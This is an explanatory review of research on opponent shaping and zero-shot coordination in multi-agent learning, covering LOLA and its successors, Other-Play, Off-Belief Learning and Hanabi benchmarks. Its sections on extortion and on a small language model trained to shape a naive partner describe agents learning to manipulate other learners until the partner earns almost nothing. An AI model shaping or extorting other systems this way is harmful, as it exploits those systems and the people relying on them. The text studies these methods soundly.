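In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 in that round, and the other player's cooperation raises it by 2. If the other player reacts only to the last move and the discount factor is 0.96, cooperating is worthwhile only if it raises the other player's probability of cooperating next time by more than 1/(2 × 0.96), or about 52 percentage points. Few randomly initialised policies react that strongly, so each player's gradient usually points towards defection.

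Reciprocating would give the other player a reason to cooperate, but a naive learner's gradient includes only the reward it gives up by reciprocating, not the effect on what the other player learns. In 50 training runs, Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of naive learners ended up averaging −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 that each player gets when both always defect.

### Differentiating through the other player's learning

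*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, or LOLA, adds the missing effect. Foerster developed it while working at OpenAI, with co-authors there and at Oxford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the two players' policy parameters, and let $V^1$ and $V^2$ be their expected discounted rewards. A naive player 1 takes gradient steps to increase $V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2)$. A LOLA player instead tries to increase its reward as it will be after player 2's next learning step:

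$$V^1(\theta^1,\, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2), \qquad \text{where} \quad \Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

This assumes that player 2 is a naive learner with step size $\eta$. If the step is small, the objective is approximately

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2).$$

The step $\Delta\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$, because player 2 learns from playing against player 1. LOLA differentiates through this dependence. With step size $\delta$ for player 1, the update is

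$$\Delta\theta^1 = \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1 \;+\; \delta\eta\, \big(\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1\big)^{T}\, \nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2.$$

The first term is the ordinary naive gradient. In the second, $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ gives the changes in player 2's policy that would benefit player 1, and $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2} V^2$ gives the effect of player 1's parameters on the direction in which player 2 learns. Their product moves player 1 towards policies that teach player 2 something useful to player 1. (Foerster and colleagues left out a further term, which comes from the dependence of $\nabla_{\theta^2} V^1$ on $\theta^1$.)

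A simplified game shows how this can produce tit-for-tat. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability $c$ whatever has happened. Player 1 cooperates with probability $q$ after player 2 has defected and $q + r$ after player 2 has cooperated, so $r$ measures how strongly it reciprocates. Over many rounds, the average payoffs are

$$V^1 = -2 - q - rc + 2c, \qquad V^2 = -2 - c + 2q + 2rc.$$

The naive gradient for $r$ is $-c$, so a naive player 1 reciprocates less and less. Player 2's gradient is $2r - 1$, which rises by 2 for every unit of $r$, and player 1 gains $2 - r$ for every unit of $c$. LOLA therefore adds $2\eta(2-r)$ to the gradient for $r$. If $c$ is 0.5 and $r$ is 0, the total gradient is $-0.5 + 4\eta$, so player 1 learns to reciprocate if $\eta$ is greater than 0.125. LOLA adds no such term for the probability $q$, because being generous after a defection doesn't change player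 2's incentive, and the naive gradient reduces $q$ to zero. Player 1 ends up cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection. Once $r$ is above one half, player 2's gradient favours cooperation.

### What LOLA achieved

In the full game, a policy consists of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each combination of moves in the previous round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of constant cooperation. By Foerster and colleagues' measure, they played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81%. When the agents estimated their gradients from sampled games instead of calculating them exactly, the average fell to −1.17 and the probability to 66%. The payoffs are clearer evidence than this measure, which gave about 20% for naive pairs even though their payoffs show almost constant defection.

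A separate experiment mixed the two kinds of learner:

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's average payoff | Player 2's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

An agent gets a higher reward by switching from naive learning to LOLA, whichever of these two rules the other player uses. A naive learner also benefits from meeting a LOLA agent. Compared with permanent defection, the LOLA agent's reward is 0.72 higher and the naive learner's is 0.46 higher.

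A second-order LOLA agent assumes its opponent uses ordinary LOLA and tries to exploit that. It did slightly worse than an ordinary LOLA agent would have in its place. Foerster and colleagues took this as an encouraging sign that LOLA wouldn't start an arms race, but warned that an adversary might exploit LOLA by using a global search instead of gradients.

LOLA agents also played the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a small grid where red and blue coins appear. An agent scores 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents take every coin they can, each scores zero on average. Naive agents took coins regardless of colour, while about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour. These LOLA agents had access to each other's network parameters. When they had to infer a model of the other agent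 from its actions instead, the share fell to about 60%.

### Two riders who push too hard

LOLA can also make both players worse off. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, work from Oxford, DeepMind and University College London, constructed an example with two riders who face opposite directions on a tandem. They push forwards with forces $x$ and $y$, where negative numbers mean pedalling backwards, and try to minimise the losses

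$$L^1 = (x+y)^2 - 2x, \qquad L^2 = (x+y)^2 - 2y.$$

To move together, one rider must pedal backwards, so that $x + y$ is near zero, but each prefers to pedal forwards. Naive learners stop when $x + y = 1$, because neither can reduce its own loss by a small change. The two losses sum to zero at every such point.

Each LOLA rider predicts that pushing harder will make the other ease off, so both push harder. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at $x + y = 4/3$, where the average loss is 4/9 instead of 0. LOLA therefore fails to preserve the game's *fixed points*, where every player's own gradient is zero. Even if the riders start at a fixed point, the shaping term pushes them away from it.

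Leaving out the shaping term gives an older method, LookAhead, in which each player anticipates the other's next step but doesn't try to influence it. Letcher and colleagues proved that LookAhead converges to stable fixed points if it starts close enough to them and the learning rate is small enough. But its agents mostly defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

Stable Opponent Shaping, or SOS, combines both methods by multiplying the shaping term by a number $p$ between 0 and 1. At each step, the algorithm reduces $p$ if the full LOLA update would point too far away from LookAhead's. It also makes $p$ very small when the players' own gradients are nearly zero, as they are near a fixed point. SOS has the same local guarantee as LookAhead and matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma. In the tandem game, its average loss was 0.

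The guarantee covers bad fixed points as well as good ones. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium. Letcher and colleagues let the second rule take effect only very close to a fixed point, to keep SOS from settling in a poor one. In the tandem game, both riders would be better off on average at $x + y = 1/2$, which is not a fixed point.

### Does a correct model of the other player help?

When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. Letcher and colleagues suspected that this was why the riders in the tandem game pushed too hard. *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022), a paper written mainly at Oxford, tested this idea.

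The obvious correction is to assume that the opponent uses LOLA, then that it uses LOLA against a LOLA agent, and so on, but the updates may never settle down. In the tandem game with a learning rate of 1, if both riders start at zero, the naive update is 2, LOLA's is 6, and the next two orders give 14 and 30. COLA instead trains two neural networks, $f_1$ and $f_2$, to output updates that are correct predictions of each other:

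$$f_1 = -\alpha\, \nabla_{\theta^1} L^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + f_2), \qquad f_2 = -\alpha\, \nabla_{\theta^2} L^2(\theta^1 + f_1, \theta^2)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the look-ahead rate, the learning rate each player assumes for the other. Training reduces the difference between the two sides of each equation, which avoids working through an infinite series of assumptions.

Willi and colleagues proved that agents with correct models of each other can still fail to preserve fixed points, and the riders trained with COLA also pushed too hard. So the mistaken assumption about the other learner can't be the whole explanation, and having two agents try to influence each other seems to be a problem in itself.

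COLA did improve results in other games. In an ultimatum game, player 1 can offer to split 10 dollars equally or to keep 8, and player 2 can accept the unfair offer or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. At a high look-ahead rate, COLA was the only method tested that consistently reached the equal split. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and a driver gains by going straight only if the other swerves. Agents trained with COLA swerved, while those trained with SOS or the usual approximate form of LOLA crashed.

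In the prisoner's dilemma, every method led to mutual defection at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1.0, COLA came close to the best total payoff with a noisy strategy. Willi and colleagues call this strategy similar to tit-for-tat in their results, but their introduction says COLA does not find tit-for-tat. COLA needs the opponent's payoffs, parameters and gradients, and the researchers tested it only on small two-player games.

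### The same behaviour, stored differently

A player can store the same policy in different ways, and LOLA's results depend on which way the player uses. Suppose one player stores a number $\theta$ and cooperates with log-odds $\theta$, while another stores $\phi$ and cooperates with log-odds $2\phi$. If $\theta = 2\phi$, they behave identically. But the gradient with respect to $\phi$ is twice as large, and any change in $\phi$ changes the log-odds by twice that amount, so a gradient step with the same learning rate changes the second player's log-odds four times as much. In a neural network, many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and a step may also alter behaviour in several situations at once.

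Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2022), from Toronto and Oxford, found in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that the way a policy is parameterised could determine whether LOLA learned to cooperate. When they stored the five log-odds of a prisoner's dilemma policy in a mixed-up but equivalent form, LOLA never found tit-for-tat. It also failed more often when neural networks represented the policies.

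Their method, POLA, measures the size of an update by how much it changes behaviour. Player 1 looks for new parameters $\theta^{1\prime}$ that minimise

$$L^1\big(\pi_{\theta^{1\prime}},\, \pi_{\theta^{2\prime}}\big) + \beta\, D\big(\pi_{\theta^1} \,\|\, \pi_{\theta^{1\prime}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\theta^{2\prime}}$ is player 2's policy after it has made a similar update in response, $D$ measures the difference between player 1's old and new action probabilities, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for that difference. Since every term depends only on what the players do, two policies that behave identically still behave identically after the update, provided that the minimum is unique. Finding the exact minimum is usually impractical, so the experiments approximated it with many small gradient steps.

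In a prisoner's dilemma where the agents' recurrent networks could use the whole history of play, LOLA agents often learned to defect, while POLA agents nearly always cooperated with each other. The POLA agents defected against an opponent programmed always to defect, so their cooperation wasn't unconditional. In the Coin Game, POLA agents came close to the best cooperative score, while LOLA agents quickly learned to defect. Zhao and colleagues warn against comparing these Coin Game results directly with the 2017 results for LOLA. POLA did nearly as well when agents had to infer a model of the other player, a requirement that had weakened LOLA. Its main drawback is that each update requires a large number of simulated games.

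### Learning to shape over many episodes

All the methods above look only a short way ahead and need to calculate how the opponent learns. A player trying to teach another to cooperate may have to accept losses for many rounds of learning before it benefits. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), from Foerster's group at Oxford, therefore treats shaping as a reinforcement learning problem of its own.

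Their method, M-FOS, adds a second game on top of the original one. One step of this *meta-game* is a whole episode of the ordinary game:

1. The meta-agent observes how the previous episode went and chooses the policy its player will use in the next.
2. The players play the episode, and the meta-agent receives its player's total reward.
3. The opponent learns from the episode by whatever rule it uses.
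4. After many such steps, the meta-agent's own parameters change to increase the reward summed over all the episodes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a training sequence contained 100 opponent updates, so the meta-agent could learn that giving up reward early would bring more later. Lu and colleagues trained it with PPO and with a genetic algorithm, and neither method needs the opponent's learning rule or its derivatives. But the opponent starts over with each sequence, so training requires a learner that the researchers can reset and retrain thousands of times. In the simple games, the meta-agent also saw the opponent's policy directly. A company could meet these conditions in a simulator, but it couldn't reset a rival's deployed system.

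A shaper needs memory to notice how its partner is changing. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023), from University College London, Oxford and DeepMind, distinguishes the *history* of the current episode from the *context* of earlier ones. A player needs the history to answer a defection with a defection, and the context to tell what its partner has been learning. M-FOS uses two policies to hold this information. The paper's method, Shaper, uses one recurrent network that keeps its memory between episodes and clears it only when a new partner arrives.

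Researchers tested Shaper in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where players walk around and collect resources, so cooperating takes a sequence of moves. Shaper earned 22.4 per episode and its naive partner earned 21.5, while the naive baselines earned between 5.6 and 7.0 per player. M-FOS, another shaping agent, earned 15.5 when trained with evolutionary search, less than its partner's 23.9. When trained with reinforcement learning, M-FOS raised the scores only to about 7.4 and 7.3.

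Researchers at the Mila institute in Montreal later looked for ways to shape opponents that need less computation. LOQA (2024) assumes that the other player usually chooses actions with high Q-values. Its agents estimate how their own behaviour affects those values, so they don't have to differentiate through the opponent's learning step. Advantage Alignment (2025) simplifies this further by building reciprocity into an ordinary policy-gradient update as an extra term. An agent becomes more likely to choose actions that also benefit the other player if the interaction has so far gone better than it expected, and less likely if it has gone worse.

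### Extortion

An agent that learns to shape opponents for its own benefit may find a strategy with a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relationship between the two players' payoffs. These *zero-determinant* strategies include extortion, in which the extortioner always takes the larger share of any gain over mutual defection.

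For example, with the payoffs used here, a player could cooperate with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 30% |
| Only the other player cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Over many rounds, the extortioner's gain over −2 is then three times the other player's, whatever the other player does. If the other player always defects, both get −2. The other player gets −1.79 if it cooperates half the time and −1.57 if it always cooperates, so a naive learner learns to cooperate. The extortioner then gets −0.71, more than the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

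Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS was, to their knowledge, the first method to learn a strategy of this kind. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), M-FOS switches between extortion and plain defection once the partner cooperates consistently. M-FOS also got more than the mutual-cooperation payoff against LOLA, so LOLA's resistance to second-order LOLA didn't protect it from an opponent that could plan over many updates.

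In the Coin Game, Shaper earned 4.6 per episode while its partner lost 3.4, whereas both players scored close to zero with naive baselines. Khan and colleagues argue that the Coin Game is inadequate for testing these methods because its flaws allow simple strategies to shape a partner. Even so, Shaper made its partner much worse off in this game and shared the gains almost equally in another, so it clearly has no general tendency towards fairness.

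### Can language models shape one another?

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, of University College London and the University of Bologna, studied this question in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which they describe as the first such investigation. They used PPO to train two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model, on repeated games with two options per player. The models chose by producing a single token, such as C or D, and couldn't talk to each other or reason in text before choosing.

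One model, a naive learner, received the rules and the previous round's moves, and updated its parameters after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, also received a running count of each outcome, such as how often both had cooperated, and updated only after each trial of five episodes. It could therefore learn how its behaviour affected four of its partner's updates in each trial, since the fifth came after the last episode. After training, each pair played 100 games.

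| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a changed reward for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

These are average rewards per round, on a different scale from the earlier prisoner's dilemma payoffs. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. Pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs, while the shaper consistently led its partner to hunt the stag.

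The result in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma is worse for the partner than extortion. An extorted player still does better by cooperating than by defecting, but this partner earned 0.10 per round when it could have secured at least 1 by always defecting. Garcia Segura and colleagues observed that the shaper first reduced its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while the partner kept cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly until the partner earned almost nothing. The partner may have kept cooperating because by then it rarely defected and so had few chances to learn that defecting earned more.

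The shaper had more information than its partner. In a control experiment, a naive learner that also received a summary of the current episode didn't shape its partner effectively, so the extra information doesn't account for the result. The result also held when the partner's initial probability of cooperating was about 25%, 50% or 75%.

The study provides little evidence about current large models, which can reason and negotiate before acting. This kind of shaping also works only on a model that keeps learning from its interactions. A deployed model with fixed parameters may adapt within a conversation, but it won't apply what it learned from one opponent to the next unless its developer stores the interactions or trains on them. Garcia Segura and colleagues identify continually learning models as the likely targets, and note that an attacker wouldn't need access to the target's internals.

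### Who shapes whom?

The case that shaping leads to cooperation is strongest when both players do it. Two LOLA agents nearly reach full cooperation out of self-interest, and each has a reason to choose LOLA over naive learning. Lu and colleagues report that two M-FOS agents reach socially optimal outcomes. If shaping became common, an agent that tried to extort others might mostly meet agents that can punish it.

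However, M-FOS agents didn't reach this outcome from independent training alone. Lu and colleagues explain that two meta-agents learning side by side are again independent learners in a general-sum game, and the result depends heavily on where they start. They therefore trained each agent first against naive learners and gradually replaced the naive learners with other M-FOS agents. Separate companies training their own agents would have no obvious reason to follow the same schedule, so the problem of how independent learners can find a good equilibrium remains for meta-agents.

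When only one agent can shape the other's learning, the outcome depends on the game and on what the shaper wants. In the stag hunt, a self-interested shaper helps its partner because it can't catch the stag alone. In chicken, shaping only determines who gets the larger share of a combined payoff that stays at about 4. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper does best when its partner cooperates and it defects. The developer with more computing power, or with a copy of the other side's model to practise on, is more likely to do the shaping.

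Changing the shaper's goal can produce cooperation. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave the shaper its highest reward for mutual cooperation (last row of the table), it taught its ordinary, self-interested partner to cooperate. They found that rewarding the shaper for the sum of both players' payoffs would not achieve this, because in equilibrium the shaper would cooperate while its partner defected.

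## How can an agent cooperate with a partner it has never met?

Opponent shaping takes time because the shaper has to influence its partner over many rounds of learning. Two delivery robots from different makers that meet once in a doorway don't have that time. They may not need to change each other's goals, since both only have to get through, but they can still fail if each predicts that the other will give way.

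Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reduce the problem to a one-move game. Two players who can't talk each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same one, the team gets that lever's reward, and otherwise it gets nothing. The reward is 1.0 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the other.

A pair that trains together by self-play settles on one of the 1.0 levers, depending on its random starting point, and then scores 1.0 every time. A second pair, trained separately, settles on a lever in the same way. If one player from each pair is then teamed with the other, they choose the same lever one time in nine on average, for an average score of 0.11. Two strangers do best to pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one both can pick out independently. The other nine differ only in position, and the two pairs may not even number them alike. The 0.9 lever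 would still be the better choice if its reward were only 0.12. But a method such as VDN would never choose it, because VDN looks for the highest reward a team can earn with itself.

*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating with an independently trained partner without practicing together first. Hu and colleagues imagine several designers whose agents must interact in games that nobody knows yet. The designers may agree on a learning algorithm in advance, but not on what their agents will do. Researchers test this with *cross-play*, in which they train several teams separately with the same algorithm and then swap the members. The gap between a method's self-play and cross-play scores shows how much its teams depend on habits that outsiders don't share.

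Cooperation also depends partly on whether the partner has prepared for strangers. In *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent trained to do well with many ordinary self-play agents would pull one of the 1.0 levers at random, because those agents pull the 1.0 levers.

Foerster and his co-authors on the 2020 paper all worked at Facebook AI Research, as did the whole team behind Off-Belief Learning, which followed in early 2021. Both papers came out before Foerster returned to Oxford that autumn, so the two best-known methods in this area aren't Oxford work, although his Oxford group later took up the subject.

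### Why Hanabi tempts agents into private codes

The usual test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a stack in each colour from 1 to 5 and gets a point for every card it places, so a perfect score is 25.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends one of the team's eight hint tokens. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in the partner's hand. Discarding a card or completing a stack earns a token back. The team has three lives and loses one for each card played out of order. Under the usual scoring, losing all three lives reduces the score to zero.

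Because hint tokens are scarce, a team does better if a hint conveys more than its literal content. If two players agree to name a card's colour only when the card is ready to play, "green" also means "play this card". Such rules were used in Hanabi before deep learning was applied to the game. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which introduced the game as a benchmark, describes a hand-written agent that treated hinted cards as playable.

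Agents trained by self-play develop strange codes, much as the DIAL teams did with the light in the switch riddle. Hu and colleagues found two agents from separate training runs whose codes worked well within their own teams but gave the same colour hint different meanings. One agent used the hint to mean "discard your first card", and the other understood it as "play your second card".

### Other-Play: training across relabelled games

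Other-Play prevents some of these codes by making the players practise with different labels. A *symmetry* of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and payoffs unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1.0 levers, or swapping red and blue throughout Hanabi. Let $\Phi$ be the set of known symmetries, $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ the two players' policies, and $J$ the team's expected reward. Self-play maximises $J(\pi^1,\pi^2)$. Other-Play maximises

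$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\; J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the second player's policy after a random relabelling. A pair that always pulls the third lever gets 1.0 from the self-play objective. Under Other-Play, the relabelling moves the partner's choice to any of the nine equal levers, so the same plan is worth only 1/9. No symmetry moves the 0.9 lever, so pulling it is still worth 0.9.

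In each Hanabi training game, each player sees the five colours under its own random relabelling, chosen from 120 possibilities. A hint that one player gives as "red" may reach the other as "yellow", so the team gains nothing by giving red and yellow different secret meanings. The rest of the training algorithm stays the same, but the designer has to know beforehand which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

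Hu and colleagues added this to SAD, then the strongest reinforcement learning method for Hanabi. They also tried a side task in which agents learned to predict whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or neither. They trained 12 agents with each combination, varying the random seed and the network design.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
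| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the side task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The agents in the first row play almost perfectly with their own partners but score about a tenth as much with one another. Other-Play closes much of the gap and barely lowers self-play scores. The side task alone helps slightly more, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about their cards. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) also reports a clear gap for Other-Play, with 12 newly trained agents scoring 23.1 in self-play and 16.88 in cross-play.

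Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, though teams kept their points when this happened. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks, worse on three and equally well on two. This is good evidence about these two agents, but the study tested only one agent per method.

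### Ties that relabelling can't break

Relabelling doesn't remove every private code. Hu and colleagues noticed an agent that used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Every colour means the same thing in this code, so swapping colours doesn't change it.

The 2020 paper on Other-Play gives an informal proof that it is the best algorithm for designers who can't share labels, but the proof assumes that only one policy maximises the Other-Play objective. Treutlein and colleagues gave a counterexample to this assumption, a game with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players get 1 if they pull the same lever and −1 if they don't. Before the second round, each sees which lever the other pulled.

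In the first round, the players can only choose at random, which scores 0 on average. If they match, they can guarantee another match in the second round by both repeating their lever or both switching to the other one. Either plan gives an expected total of 0.5. But if one player repeats and the other switches, they are certain to mismatch after a first-round match, and their expected total is −0.5. Relabelling the levers never turns a repeater into a switcher, so Other-Play's training doesn't penalise either plan. Treutlein and colleagues found that separate training runs learned both plans equally often, so agents from different runs average about 0 together. They suggest that ties between equally good plans may account for some of Other-Play's eight-point gap in Hanabi.

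Treutlein and colleagues also found a fix, in which each designer trains several Other-Play policies, scores them with an agreed tie-breaking function and keeps the highest scorer. In their experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights that turned the record of a game into a number. When designers could choose from up to 32 policies, their agents became almost fully compatible in both test games. The researchers also proved that Other-Play with a suitable tie-breaking function is optimal for designers who can't share labels.

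However, they regard this success as a reason to reject the formal problem, because designers have to share a random seed to get the same random network, and agreeing on a seed is as arbitrary as agreeing to pull the third lever. They instead propose letting designers share high-level ideas for an algorithm, but not code, parameters or seeds. "Repeat whatever worked" would be an acceptable way to choose between repeating and switching. They admit that they can't precisely distinguish an idea from an implementation detail.

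Sometimes no sensible tie-breaker exists. In a second game, one player has an extra task in the last round, which makes the two players distinguishable. Other-Play uses this difference to decide which player should change levers after a mismatch, even though the extra task gives no reason to pick one player over the other. Strangers would do better to choose at random again, but that policy scores lower under the formal objective, so an algorithm that is optimal under that objective would not find it.

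### Off-Belief Learning: taking hints literally

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) controls what an agent infers from its partner's actions. If a partner points out a green card, the card is certainly green, which the researchers call *grounded* information. To infer that the card is also playable, the agent must assume that its partner follows a particular convention.

The method starts from a fixed reference policy $\pi_0$ and trains a new policy $\pi_1$. An agent following $\pi_1$ chooses its best action on the assumption that everyone has followed $\pi_0$ so far and that everyone will follow $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of a situation is therefore

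$$V(h) = \sum_{g} P(g \mid h, \pi_0)\; V^{\pi_1}(g).$$

Here $h$ is what the player has seen and done, and $g$ is a complete history of the game so far, including hidden cards. $P(g \mid h, \pi_0)$ is the probability of that history, given $h$, if everyone had played by $\pi_0$, and $V^{\pi_1}(g)$ is the expected reward when everyone continues from there with $\pi_1$. If $\pi_0$ acts at random, it gives hints about green cards whether or not they are playable, so a hint carries only its literal meaning.

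In one small game, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing any reward, remove a wall for a penalty of 5 so that Bob can see the animal, or end the game for a reward of 1. Bob gains 10 for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess. Self-play teams learn to signal with the light, but half of them use "on" for the cat and half for the dog, so agents from different teams average about 0 when paired.

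With a random $\pi_0$, Bob learns nothing from the light. He declines, because declining is worth 0.5 points and a guess is worth 0. If Alice removes the wall, he can see the animal and guess correctly, which earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, more than Alice can get in any other way. All the first-level agents found this solution. An agent trained only to do well with a random partner does best to take the 1 point instead, because a random Bob may guess wrongly even when he can see the animal.

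In Hanabi, a network first learns to estimate a player's hidden cards from games played by $\pi_0$. During Q-learning, the algorithm repeatedly samples a hand for the player from these estimates, simulates the partner's reply under the current $\pi_1$, and uses the outcome as the learning target. Researchers can repeat the procedure with $\pi_1$ as the new reference policy to train a second-level agent. This agent is trained on the assumption that its partner gives useful hints, as a first-level agent would, so it can infer more from them.

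The table gives results for two-player Hanabi. The last column shows scores with a partner trained to imitate human players, using records from an online games site.

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With the human imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
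| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level 1 agents score nearly 21 points without any conventions, so private codes add only about three points to a strong team's score. By level 4, the agents have regained those points and still cooperate with agents from other training runs. Hu and colleagues proved that the method yields a single policy for any given reference policy and exploration setting, a property Other-Play lacks.

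A unique policy can still be a poor one. The proof covers games where players take turns, but in the lever game they move at the same time. Hu and colleagues suggest handling simultaneous moves by putting them in sequence and hiding the first move from the second player. Suppose the second player assumes that the first pulled one of the ten levers at random. Each 1.0 lever then has an expected value of 0.1 and the 0.9 lever has one of 0.09, so the second player picks one of the nine 1.0 levers, and so does the first. They match one time in nine, the same rate as strangers trained by self-play. Off-Belief Learning doesn't help here because it keeps agents from inventing meanings for actions they observe, and players in the lever game observe none.

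Agents trained this way also can't form a new convention with a partner during a game, as people often do. Hu and colleagues think that overcoming this limit requires fundamentally new methods.

### Human data and human stand-ins

High cross-play scores show that agents can cooperate with others trained by the same algorithm. People don't follow that algorithm, and live tests with them are expensive and hard to repeat. One such test, in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), compared two AI agents with human experts who had played more than 500 hours of Hanabi. The agents and experts all played under random usernames. Both agents scored higher overall with unfamiliar partners than the experts did, but the experts scored higher than the agents when the partner was an expert. This second comparison is uncertain because the groups were small.

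Foerster's Oxford group tried to make such tests repeatable. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) used 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from the website hanab.live to build four artificial partners. They began with *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to predict what a person would do next. Clones fail when a game reaches an unfamiliar situation. The three-player clones scored zero in about 71% of games with copies of themselves.

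The researchers therefore let the clones practise by self-play, using IPPO, while penalising them for moving away from human behaviour:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPPO}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{clone}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}\big)$$

The last term measures how far the improved partner's action probabilities differ from the clone's, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that difference. After this training, the three-player partners scored zero in only 0.27% of games. They gave hints about as often as people do, and in two-player games their most likely action matched the human's 63% of the time, slightly less often than the clones' did. Dizdarević and colleagues hadn't yet tested the partners in live games with people. The website's players also share conventions, so the challenge measures how well an agent plays with that community. A casual player might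 respond differently.

Entrants may train on 3,079 published games. The team keeps the partners on its own server and gives each entrant 1,000 games with them, which makes it hard to tailor an agent to the test. These were the average scores when the challenge opened:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | not tested |
| Agent trained to partner a clone | 19.41 | 11.89 |
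| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 12.87 |
| Clone improved by self-play | 12.76 | 14.03 |
| IPPO (self-play) | 10.16 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.91 | 14.62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 14.38 |
| Clone | 2.12 | 3.31 |
| *Agent trained to partner a clone, using all the data* | 22.59 | 18.80 |

(Fictitious Co-Play trains an agent to work with a population of self-play agents, including earlier versions of them.)

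Off-Belief Learning used no human games and beat every method that had the small set. But the last row, which uses more data than the challenge allows, shows that human games help when there are enough of them. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that researchers lack a good way to use a small number of games.

The challenge also tests how well agents predict human moves, but this was a poor indicator of how good a partner an agent would be. The two-player clone predicted moves best of all the entries within the data limit but scored lowest as a partner. The agent trained to work with a clone predicted moves very badly but came second as a partner.

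DeepSeek-R1, a language model with no special training for Hanabi, ranked first in the three-player table, although it played only 100 games and the table did not include Off-Belief Learning. In two-player games its median score was zero, even with a description of the conventions, so it lost all its lives in at least half of those games.

### Did Overcooked measure coordination?

Researchers also used Overcooked, a simplified version of a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. Agents that did well with copies of themselves often did badly with people or other agents, and researchers interpreted this as a coordination problem. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues questioned this interpretation in *OvercookedV2* (2025), another paper from Foerster's Oxford group.

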